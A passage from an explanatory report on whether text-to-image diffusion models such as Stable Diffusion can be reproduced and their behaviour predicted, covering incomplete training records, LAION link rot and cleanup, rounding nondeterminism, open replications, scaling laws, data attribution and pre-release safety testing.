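Even these fairly open records contradict each other. The overview card has two entries for v1-4, one with 225,000 steps and the other with 195,000 on v1-3's data. CompVis, the research group behind the first versions, says each version continued from the one before, which does not match the cards either. The 225,000-step entry is probably right, because the v1-5 card supports it. An outsider who followed the wrong record would start from different weights or train on different pictures.

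The v1-5 card also gives the optimiser, the learning rate and a batch of 2,048 images, but neither the training seed nor the order of the images. The order matters more than it did for the ImageNet models, which went through their whole dataset about 80 times. If the batch size was the same throughout, the first stage of v1-1 processed 485 million examples. *LAION-5B* (2022) counts 2.3 billion English pairs, so the model trained on at most about a fifth of them at that stage. The order therefore also decided which pictures the model trained on, and a rerun with another order would use a mostly different fifth. Judging by the experiments on separate sets of faces, two random samples this large should lead to similar pictures of common subjects, but the results could differ considerably for a subject that appears in only a few dozen pictures.

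An outsider can still download the checkpoints, the autoencoder and the text encoder, and can apply the published thresholds to LAION's list. They can reuse the text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, but cannot rebuild it because its exact training data are unknown (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *CommonCanvas*). The record also lacks the seed, the order of the images and a list of the pictures that the developers managed to download.

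### Pictures behind expiring links

LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the collection, distributed links to the pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Besides the link, each of the 5.8 billion entries contains the text that accompanied the image on its page, the image's size and a few estimates, such as the probability of a watermark. Anyone who wants to train on the collection has to download the pictures from thousands of unrelated websites, which change and disappear.

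*Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023) checked 24 datasets with more than 270 million links and found over 20 per cent of the content gone. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found about 10 per cent of its LAION links dead. The study set out to test whether one can tell which pictures Stable Diffusion had trained on, but the dead links made it impossible to be certain that any given picture had been in the training set. Gokaslan and colleagues could obtain only 1.1 billion images, about half of LAION's English set, and they blame link rot.

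A recent crawl suggests that a loss of one-tenth and a loss of one-half could both be right, because many links still return a file but not a usable image. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, tried 372 million links from DataComp, another public collection of web addresses. By April 2026 they had downloaded a file from 76.1 per cent of the links, but a usable image from only 39.6 per cent.

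| Reason for losing an image | Share of links tried |
|---|---|
| Image smaller than 256 pixels on its shorter side | 34.9% |
| Website refused the request | 6.5% |
| Page not found | 6.4% |
| Web domain not found | 2.9% |

The largest loss came from the crawler's size limit, not from dead links. If Gokaslan and colleagues' count also leaves out rejected images, it overstates how much of LAION has disappeared. A refused request doesn't prove that an image is gone either, since the website may block automated downloads.

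The missing pictures are probably not a random sample. When an online shop closes, its whole catalogue of pictures disappears, so the surviving links may under-represent some subjects far more than the overall percentage suggests. A working link can also lead to a different picture from the one it led to in 2022. Downloaders can detect replacements using image fingerprints that LAION calculated in early 2023. These cannot restore the originals, and they were made after Stable Diffusion 1 was trained.

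LAION took the list itself offline after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported on 19 December 2023 that 1,008 of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. It urged everyone who held a copy to delete or clean it. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned successor, Re-LAION-5B. According to LAION (2024), child protection organisations supplied fingerprints of known illegal material. These matched 2,236 links, so LAION could remove those links without opening them.

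It also removed many legal images. One version of Re-LAION-5B drops about 65 million entries, or 1.1 per cent, because both the image classifier's result and the wording of the text were suspicious. A stricter version drops 176 million, or 3 per cent, by excluding everything with an estimated probability of being unsafe above 0.45. That threshold lies between those of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, and the 2.0 filter removed enough pictures of people for users to notice. LAION calls the effect on the dataset's size insignificant, though some subjects may have lost far more than 3 per cent of their images.

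Nobody can now rebuild the exact training set of Stable Diffusion 1 from public sources, and the illegal material in it should not be recovered.

### What the written recipe leaves out

Developers of commercial models usually publish less than this. LAION complains that developers of closed systems such as DALL·E, and of many models with downloadable weights, don't disclose their training data or how they assembled it. Competition is an obvious motive, since a carefully filtered and captioned dataset is expensive to make and easy to copy. Legal risk is probably another. Gokaslan and colleagues cite several copyright lawsuits over the alleged use of LAION images, and a published list of training images would help photographers show that a company had used their work.

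Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. Stable Diffusion 1 came with a program that checks finished images for unsafe content, and its developers hid the list of concepts it checks for to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. A company may keep its training data filters secret for the same reason.

Captions are especially hard to reconstruct from a short description. Oh and colleagues compared three collections of machine-written captions for CC12M, a public set of about 12 million web images. The captions average 12 words in one collection, 72 in another and 90 in the third, PixelProse. Every PixelProse caption opens with a stock phrase such as "The image shows", while almost none do in the other two collections. People seldom begin a prompt for an image generator with such a phrase.

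To retrace a model, an outsider needs both the name of the captioning model and the instructions it was given. Oh and colleagues kept the captioning model fixed and changed only its instructions, from a plain request for detail to rules for writing captions in the order of a user's prompt. The number of claims in the first 64 words that the picture supported rose by 3.0 to 3.6 per caption. Other AI models counted and checked the claims, so the exact figures are debatable, but two checkers from different developers both showed an increase.

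Some omissions are less deliberate. When a long run breaks down, engineers restart it from a saved checkpoint. Patel, Yuen and colleagues, in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, mention hardware failures and restarts only because they added to the cost. Unless the checkpoint includes the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, the restarted run will use different noise and perhaps different pictures. An engineer may also lower the learning rate after a bad stretch, or remove a faulty batch of data. These events belong in a training log, and a paper describing a method has little reason to include them.

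Tuning after the main run is short but can change a model a lot, as Friedrich and colleagues' experiment with 3,350 attractive pictures showed. An outsider who doesn't know about this stage will look for the cause of those changes in the wrong part of the recipe.

### Why identical runs drift apart

Even the original developers, repeating a run with the same data and training seed, will probably get different weights because of rounding.

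Many training programs do most of their arithmetic in a 16-bit format. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the usual version of this format can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which the computer rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 has the same result. If it adds the two 1s first, the answer is different:

$$(2048+1)+1\to 2048,\qquad 2048+(1+1)\to 2050$$

Number formats with more digits reduce the rounding error but do not remove it. Every training step computes many sums of many numbers, including one that adds up the weight corrections from all the images in the batch.

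The hardware affects how the program groups those sums. For Stable Diffusion 1, the developers split each batch of 2,048 images across 256 processors, and each processor handled two groups of four images before the program combined the results. When Patel and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 2, they used the same batch size but put 16 images on each of 128 processors. The two arrangements would give the same average in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at different points in each. Even on the same machines, some fast routines add partial results in the order they arrive, which can change from one run to the next.

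A simplified calculation shows how a small difference can grow. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between two runs in one weight after $k$ steps, $\eta$ the learning rate and $h$ the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weight changes. If each step moves the weight in proportion to the slope, then

$$\delta_{k+1}\approx(1-\eta h)\,\delta_k$$

The difference shrinks where the loss curves upwards like a bowl ($h$ is positive), provided the learning rate is not too high, and grows where the loss curves downwards like the top of a hill ($h$ is negative). Growth of 0.01 per cent per step would multiply a difference by 22,000 over 100,000 steps. The formula is only a rough description of the process, because a real network has hundreds of millions of interacting weights and rounding introduces new differences at every step.

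A developer can prevent the drift by making the software add numbers in the same order every time. Common training libraries have a setting for this, but it rules out some of the fastest routines, so training usually takes longer. The slowdown depends on the network and the processor. The developer must also keep the same type and number of processors and the same software versions, and save the complete state of the run at every restart. An outsider with different machines would have to find routines that give identical results on those machines and the developer's, which is much harder.

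Exact repetition is hardly worth the effort for most purposes, since runs of SiT that differed only in rounding had nearly the same FID. It is more useful for auditing. If a developer claims that certain weights came from certain data, an auditor who repeats the run and gets exactly the same weights has very strong evidence for the claim. If the result is only close, the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept.

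### Rebuilding Stable Diffusion 2

The best-known attempts to reconstruct a published model targeted Stable Diffusion 2. Patel and colleagues at MosaicML, which sold tools for training large models, reported training a comparable model from scratch for $47,700. They estimated that with further improvements, a run would take 6.8 days and about 21,000 processor-hours. Gokaslan and colleagues report that Stability AI's own figure for the original was 200,000 processor-hours.

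They kept the original's batch size and number of training images but changed the training program. They compressed all the pictures and encoded all the captions once, before training, instead of on every pass. They ran some layers at lower precision, which left the loss curve unchanged in their tests. They also averaged the weights only over the last 50,000 of 1.4 million steps. With a decay of 0.9999, everything before that point would have contributed only $0.9999^{50{,}000}\approx0.7$ per cent of the final average, so leaving it out should have almost no effect.

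MosaicML's post supports the speed and cost figures in detail but does not compare the model's images with those of Stable Diffusion 2. The company also published its code, with settings for both training stages. In the instructions reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the main setting users must fill in is the dataset's location.

Gokaslan and colleagues, some of them from the same company, then tested how much the missing data matter by training versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on random subsets of the LAION images they could still reach. Measured by FID on everyday photographs, models trained on 10 million and 90 million images did about as well as one trained on 1.1 billion, and quality fell only at 1 million. By this measure, losing half the links would hardly be noticeable.

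*CommonCanvas* then replaces LAION altogether with up to 67 million Creative Commons photographs. Their licences let others store and share the pictures, so expiring links are no longer a problem. Few of the photographs had usable captions, so a captioning model wrote them. The paper's supplement describes an architecture for the smaller CommonCanvas models that is so close to Stable Diffusion 2's that the original weights load into it directly.

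People preferred images from the smaller CommonCanvas models 37 and 38 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean the models were equally good. A version using SDXL's much larger network showed no statistically significant difference from Stable Diffusion 2. That is a respectable result for so little data, but it required a larger network and does not prove that the models are equally good. The CommonCanvas paper is inconsistent about whether the comparison model was the public Stable Diffusion 2 or the researchers' own version trained on 90 million images.

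The models differ more clearly in their behaviour than in their ratings. CommonCanvas is weaker on faces and paintings, and often fails to produce a likeness of a named celebrity. When asked for Elsa from the film *Frozen*, Stable Diffusion 2 draws a recognisable Elsa, but CommonCanvas does not. The captions probably explain part of this. For a picture of Snoopy, the captioning model wrote "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", so the image model could not connect the picture with the name. Gokaslan and colleagues regard some of these failures as an advantage for copyright and privacy, though anyone trying to reproduce Stable Diffusion 2 would have to count them as errors.

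### Equal scores from very different data

A reconstruction can match the original model on a benchmark even if it was trained in an entirely different way. In *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained text-to-image models on ImageNet alone because the dataset is small, stable and widely available. The larger models needed about 500 hours on a high-end processor.

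ImageNet has class labels but no captions. When researchers trained a model with captions such as "an image of golden retriever", it scored 0.11 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions. Long machine-written descriptions of the same photographs raised the score to 0.55. The models that worked on compressed pictures began to overfit after about 200,000 steps, so the researchers also pasted parts of one training picture into another. This delayed the overfitting and gave the models more examples with several objects.

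Degeorge and colleagues report that their best results match those of FLUX, and beat Stable Diffusion 3 by 5 points on GenEval, with about a thousandth of the training images. They don't offer their models as replacements for the larger ones, and weaker results on other measurements show why. The model that scored 0.55, trained without the mixed pictures, had an FID of 6.29 against ImageNet photographs but 45.71 against everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Sehwag et al., in *Stretching Each Dollar*, report 12.7 on COCO for a model trained on 37 million public real and synthetic images. The testing procedures may differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. GenEval tests whether a model can, for example, place a red cup to the left of a dog, and a developer can train a model to do that without reproducing the range of subjects and styles that FLUX learned.

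An even stricter test is whether the rebuilt model resembles the original at the same points during training, as well as at the end. Outsiders cannot check this for most models, but Stable Diffusion 1's intermediate checkpoints make a partial test possible. Someone could load v1-2, train it for 225,000 steps on whatever remains of the listed data, and compare the result with v1-4. This would take about 460 million training examples and, at the speed and price in Patel and colleagues' estimate, should cost less than $12,000. Repeating that stage with several training seeds would show how far v1-4 lies outside the range that chance alone produces, and so how much the lost pictures matter.

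### The case for open replication

Researchers who build open models can reasonably answer much of this pessimism by pointing out that a retrained model may only need to behave like the original for practical purposes. Scientists in other fields do not expect a repeated experiment to match the first in every detail. LAION argues that open datasets and open methods of assembling them make research on large models fully reproducible, and that closed data make it impossible. "Fully" is too strong, because LAION's own dataset provides links to pictures rather than stored copies, and links can stop working.

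The repeated SiT runs suggest that an outsider should come within a few per cent of the published FID if the data are still available and the code is public. Rebuilding has also become cheap. Sehwag et al. report that training their 1.16-billion-parameter model cost $1,890, and they released the training code and checkpoints.

Later projects have published more of the chain. Zeng and colleagues released a model with 3 billion weights trained only on public data. *MONET* (2026), described by Degeorge and colleagues, provides 105 million openly licensed images selected from 2.9 billion candidates, with new captions. Oh and colleagues released captions for about 490 million images and the exact instructions they gave the captioning model, but not the images themselves, so users still depend on being able to get those elsewhere.

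Open projects like these make it practical to replicate other open projects. They help much less with a commercial model, because an outsider can match its scores without knowing which pictures, captions and final tuning produced its particular tendencies.

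## Can a model's behaviour be predicted before it is trained?

Few developers can afford to train a large image model several times to see how the results vary. Instead, they try to predict the outcome by extrapolating from small runs, calculating how new data would change an existing model, or running internal tests before a release. These methods predict averages much better than a model's response to a particular request.

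### Extrapolating from small runs

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict the result of a larger one. For diffusion models, it usually has the form

$$L(C)=A\,C^{-\alpha}+\beta$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, $L$ is the loss, and the other three numbers come from the fit. The constant $\beta$ is the loss that no amount of computing can remove. Even a perfect denoiser has some loss, because it can only estimate an average of the possible clean pictures. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) makes the case for including this constant, and fits such a law to EDM2 networks with 120 million to 1.5 billion weights.

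In 2022, Peebles and Xie found that diffusion transformers that use more computing score better on FID, precision and recall. Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) at the company Luma AI ran a much larger study of text-to-image models, *Abra*. They trained six models with 60 million to 2 billion weights to study how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more training examples. They measure training data in image tokens, which are patches of the compressed picture, and a 512×512 image has 1,024 of them.

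The loss was lowest at about 200 image tokens per weight, ten times the usual figure for language models. A model with a billion weights would therefore need about 195 million training examples. Doubling the ratio, by training a smaller network on more examples within the same budget, raised the loss by less than 0.5 per cent. Training too large a network on too few examples raised it far more.

These formulas are reliable inside the range of the experiments but less so outside it. Chickering and colleagues left the smallest model out of their main analysis because it did not follow the pattern, but they also published the fit that includes it. The table shows the loss each fit predicts.

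| Arithmetic operations | Smallest model left out | Smallest model included |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 0.635 | 0.636 |
| $10^{22}$ (about the largest run) | 0.596 | 0.597 |
| $10^{25}$ | 0.541 | 0.549 |
| No limit | 0.005 | 0.387 |

The two versions are almost indistinguishable over the tested range, but they give completely different limits on how far the loss could fall. A developer planning a run a thousand times larger than any in the study would get a different forecast from each.

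*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports a forecast for an image model with 1.07 billion weights. The predicted loss was 0.6414 and the measured loss was 0.6340, an error of 1.2 per cent. However, the fitted formula puts the unavoidable loss at 0.6183. The predicted loss was 0.0231 above that and the measured loss was 0.0157 above it, so the forecast for the part that training can reduce was almost 50 per cent too high.

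#### Which score to predict

Ge, Jiang and colleagues at Adobe (2026) argue in *Chimera* that loss is the right thing to predict, because FID depends on the sampler, the guidance setting and any later tuning, while loss does not. Chickering and colleagues object that a low loss does not guarantee good pictures, so they also fitted laws to several image scores, after finding the best guidance setting for each model and score.

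All of these scores improved predictably with more computing power, but the best way to use that power differed between scores. KID, shown in the table, also measures the distance between generated and real images, using the same classifier as FID.

| Score | Best number of image tokens per weight | Trend as the budget grows |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 153 | falls slightly |
| FID | 182 | rises |
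| Loss | about 200 | flat |
| KID | 257 | rises |
| CMMD | 294 | falls |

On the same budget, a developer would train a roughly 40 per cent larger network to get the best CLIP score than to get the best CMMD, although both scores use CLIP's features. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as a good model before they can use a scaling law to choose the network's size.

The best guidance setting also fell as models became larger and trained for longer. A setting that suits a small test model will probably be too strong for the full-sized one.

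#### What the laws leave out

A scaling law applies only to the recipe it was fitted to. When Chickering and colleagues raised the image size from 256 to 768 pixels, the best number of tokens per weight rose from about 165 to 247. They kept the text encoder, autoencoder and optimiser fixed, and expect that changing these would also shift the results. They did no tuning after the main training run, so their laws do not cover the stage at which many commercial models acquire their look.

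There is also little evidence on how much the training seed shifts a large model's loss from the predicted value. Chickering and colleagues repeated training only for their three smallest models, with four seeds each. After the first 15 per cent of training, the rescaled loss curves of the three sizes had the same shape to within the variation between seeds. A developer could use this regularity to notice a run going wrong. But they could not tell from a normal loss curve that a model had become bad at drawing hands, because the loss averages over the whole training set and underspecification means that results on rare subjects can vary.

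### How much the choice of images will matter

A different kind of scaling law predicts how strongly a model will depend on the particular images in its training set. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measure this dependence by how much one generated picture reveals about which model made it. They call this quantity the model information, $I$. It is zero if all the models generate the same distribution of pictures, and large if each copies its own training images.

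Pai and colleagues trained small networks, with 7 to 83 million weights, on random samples of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet pictures, using four separate samples for each combination of sizes. Model information stayed high while the networks were copying, dropped over a wide middle range, then fell in inverse proportion to the number of training images. Larger networks needed more images before the drop began. They report that the law also predicts copying and image quality at sizes outside the range they fitted.

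The law levels off above zero even if every model trains on the same data, partly because training seeds differ and partly because the estimate is biased. More data would therefore not remove all the differences between models.

Model information also limits how much any behaviour can vary. If $P_i$ is the share of model $i$'s pictures that show some behaviour, and $\bar P$ is the average share over all models, then

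$$\text{average of }|P_i-\bar P|\;\le\;\sqrt{I/2}$$

The limit applies to any behaviour that can be defined on a picture, including ones nobody has thought to test, but it is weak for rare ones. With $I=0.02$, it allows an average difference of up to 10 percentage points, which is useful for a style that appears in half of all pictures but not for a fault that appears in one in a thousand. Guaranteeing an average difference of at most 0.1 points would require $I$ to be 10,000 times smaller, which would need about 10,000 times as many training images even if the law did not level off first.

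### Predicting the effect of new training images

Developers often want to know how adding certain pictures to the training data would change a model. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, Scarvelis and Solomon (2025) estimate this without retraining, using only the trained model and the new pictures. The calculation takes about as much computation as generating an image and working out its probability.

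The method starts from the fact that the data distribution determines the best denoiser. Suppose that new pictures replace a small share $\eta$ of the existing data. Scarvelis and Solomon derive how fast the best estimate changes as $\eta$ rises from zero. Written for the denoiser, their formula is

$$\frac{dD}{d\eta}=\frac{\nu_\sigma(x)}{\rho_\sigma(x)}\,\big(D_\nu(x;\sigma)-D_\rho(x;\sigma)\big)$$

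Here $D_\rho$ is the best denoiser for the existing data and $D_\nu$ is the best one for the new pictures alone. The fraction measures how probable the noisy picture $x$ is under the new data relative to the old. The estimate therefore moves towards the new pictures, and it moves most where $x$ looks more like them than like the existing data.

To predict how a finished image will change, the program first generates the image from a chosen starting noise and saves the intermediate noisy pictures. It evaluates the formula at each one and carries earlier changes forward, because a slightly different picture at one step leads to a different estimate at the next. This gives a pattern of pixel changes for that starting noise, which the program multiplies by $\eta$ to predict the new image.

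The earlier example with two one-pixel images, +1 and −1, shows both how the formula works and where it can fail. Adding more copies of +1 gives

$$\frac{dD}{d\eta}=1-\tanh^2(x/\sigma^2)$$

This is largest at $x=0$, where the two images are equally likely, and nearly zero where one is clearly more likely. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the share of starting noises that lead to +1 rises from 50 to 55 per cent, so 5 per cent of starting noises switch completely from one image to the other. Yet the predicted change in the finished image is zero for every starting noise that isn't exactly on the border, because a tiny increase in $\eta$ would not alter its image. Real photographs form a more continuous range, so the problem should be milder, but a method based on small changes could still miss a picture that switches from a man to a woman.

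#### How well the predictions match retraining

Scarvelis and Solomon tested the method on small U-Nets. They trained one on 10,000 CelebA faces and another on a mixture in which 495 photographs resembling "a photo of an old man" had a weight of 10 per cent. They then gave both models the same starting noises and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. In a second experiment, they added typeset characters to the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They compared the method with a simpler baseline, which matches each generated image to nearby images in the new data.

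| Test | Median correlation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, retrained from scratch | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, retrained from scratch | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| CelebA, fine-tuned on the new pictures | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| MNIST, fine-tuned on the new pictures | 0.51 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.46 means the prediction accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the actual change, and a correlation of 0.31 means about a tenth. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted change is the right size, so a prediction could match the pattern of the actual change and still be far too large or too small.

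The prediction is good enough to give a developer a rough warning, for example that a new batch of photographs will tend to add glasses to faces. It could also help the developer choose which of several batches to put through a costly test run. It is not good enough for approving a batch without retraining, because it left out most of what happened to a typical image.

Some of the shortfall may be due to chance, because two models trained from scratch differ partly at random, and nobody could predict that part from the data. Predictions may have been better for fine-tuning partly because it starts from the existing weights. Scarvelis and Solomon do not report retraining on unchanged data as a control, so the best achievable correlation is unknown.

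### Tracing a picture back to its training images

Data attribution starts from something a model produced and estimates which training images were responsible. Georgiev and colleagues give each training image $i$ a score $\tau_i$ for a chosen output $f$. To predict the output of a model trained on a subset $S'$ of the data, they add up the scores of the images in it:

$$f(S')\approx\sum_{i\in S'}\tau_i$$

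Calculating each training image's influence exactly would require retraining the model without that image. Georgiev and colleagues estimate this influence with TRAK, a method that treats the network's output as if it changed in proportion to changes in its weights. TRAK also averages over several trained networks to reduce the influence of chance.

They attribute individual sampling steps, rather than the finished picture, to training images. They stop the sampler partway, complete the picture many times with fresh noise, and count how often a feature appears. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a horse, the share of completions that a classifier recognised as horses rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500, counting down to the finished picture at step 0. The training images with the most influence at those steps therefore best explain why the picture shows a horse. Other steps may explain the background,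 and the same training image can push the sampler towards the final picture early on and away from it later.

Georgiev and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. In one test, they trained models on random subsets of the data and compared the predicted ranking of the outputs with the actual ranking. In another, they removed the images with the highest scores and trained again. They report that both tests support the method, for models trained on CIFAR-10 and for text-to-image models trained on COCO.

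Adding up scores has a weakness when a dataset contains duplicates. Removing one of two identical photographs may change nothing, while removing both may eliminate a subject, and fixed scores for the two photographs can't account for both results.

### Predicting a range of outcomes

Because TRAK averages over networks, it predicts the average effect of retraining. But a developer who removes some pictures and retrains gets only one model, which also depends on the training seed. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict the whole range of models that retraining could produce.

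One method is to train several networks on the full dataset with different seeds, estimate how each network's weights would have differed without the chosen examples, and adjust the weights accordingly. Ten networks give ten predicted outcomes, and the spread among them estimates the spread after retraining. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients, the adjusted networks' outcomes were closer than the original networks' to those of networks retrained without those examples.

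The training examples that most affect a model's average output can differ from those that most affect how much the output varies between training runs. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the separately trained networks disagree much more. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also predicted that removing certain handwritten digits would make a classifier more consistent between runs while hardly changing its average result, and retraining confirmed this.

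A safety evaluator could miss a serious problem by looking only at a model's mean rate of unsafe output. Suppose the mean is 20 per cent over training seeds, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and removing some training pictures raises the standard deviation to 4 points without changing the mean. If the rates follow a bell curve, the chance that a new run exceeds 25 per cent rises from practically zero to about one in ten.

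This view also explains why attribution methods often seem to fail when researchers remove a single example and retrain once. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the effect of one example is tiny compared with the variation between runs, so it takes many runs to see it. Their experiments used small networks that predict numbers or recognise digits. They suggest that an approximation that needs less computation could make the method practical for diffusion models, but they do not demonstrate it on one.

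### A newer model that tested slightly better

Commercial developers mostly rely on internal tests of a finished model before they release it, but those tests can fail to predict how users will react. In December 2024, Microsoft moved its Bing Image Creator service to a newer version of DALL·E 3, called PR16. On average, PR16 had scored slightly better in the company's tests than the previous version, PR13. Users complained that PR16's pictures looked lifeless, and Microsoft returned to PR13 in January 2025.

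The companies did not publish how the training of the two versions differed. PR16 may have had different data, tuning or settings, so the case is not evidence that retraining with the same recipe gives unpredictable results. It does show that the tests did not measure something that mattered to many users.

This can happen when the test prompts differ from what people request. Suppose judges prefer the new model's pictures 55 per cent of the time for everyday objects and 35 per cent of the time for atmospheric scenes. If objects make up 80 per cent of the test prompts, the new model wins 51 per cent of comparisons overall. If users ask for the two kinds equally often, it wins only 45 per cent. Reporting the two results separately would reveal the problem before release. Microsoft did not publish its tests in enough detail to show whether something like this happened with PR16.

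### Which test results carry over

Some results stay much the same when a model is retrained with the same recipe. A developer can expect nearly the same loss, and can rely on large differences in FID, such as the one between a small model and a much larger one, to persist. Behaviour with many examples in the training data also seems fairly stable, since the five models that Friedrich and colleagues trained on partly unsafe data produced unsafe output at nearly equal rates.

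Claims about a recipe need to be tested with several training seeds when the difference is small or the behaviour is rare in the data. Examples are claims that a recipe improves FID by 2 per cent or that one captioning method produces better hands. Developers should also repeat runs at high learning rates, where a run can occasionally break down. They cannot save much compute by judging the seeds early, because early checkpoints predict the final ranking poorly.

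Safety tests have to be repeated on the released model, because a few clean runs say little about the next one. Suppose that a fault appears in a share $p$ of training runs. The chance that $n$ runs all turn out clean is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault affects 45 per cent of training runs, there is still a 5 per cent chance that five runs will all be free of it. Five clean models therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a fault that affects almost half of all runs. Even 20 clean models cannot rule out a fault that affects 14 per cent. Testing the released model directly avoids this problem, and generating test images takes far less computation than training more models.

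The test should come after the last stage of tuning and use the same text encoder, guidance setting, prompt rewriting and filters that users will get. It should cover unsafe output under adversarial prompts, copying of training images, and the people and styles that appear by default. Even if none of 1,000 test images shows a fault, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 faulty images a day for a service that generates a million.

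Stable averages may be enough for many uses, but not for rare harms, where the worst picture matters. If half of a model's pictures are acceptable, an illustrator who generates ten has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting at least one acceptable picture. If retraining lowers that share to 45 per cent, the chance is still 99.7 per cent. But if a model produces an unsafe picture 1 per cent of the time for some prompt, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting one. At 2 per cent, the chance is 87 per cent. These figures assume that each picture is an independent draw.
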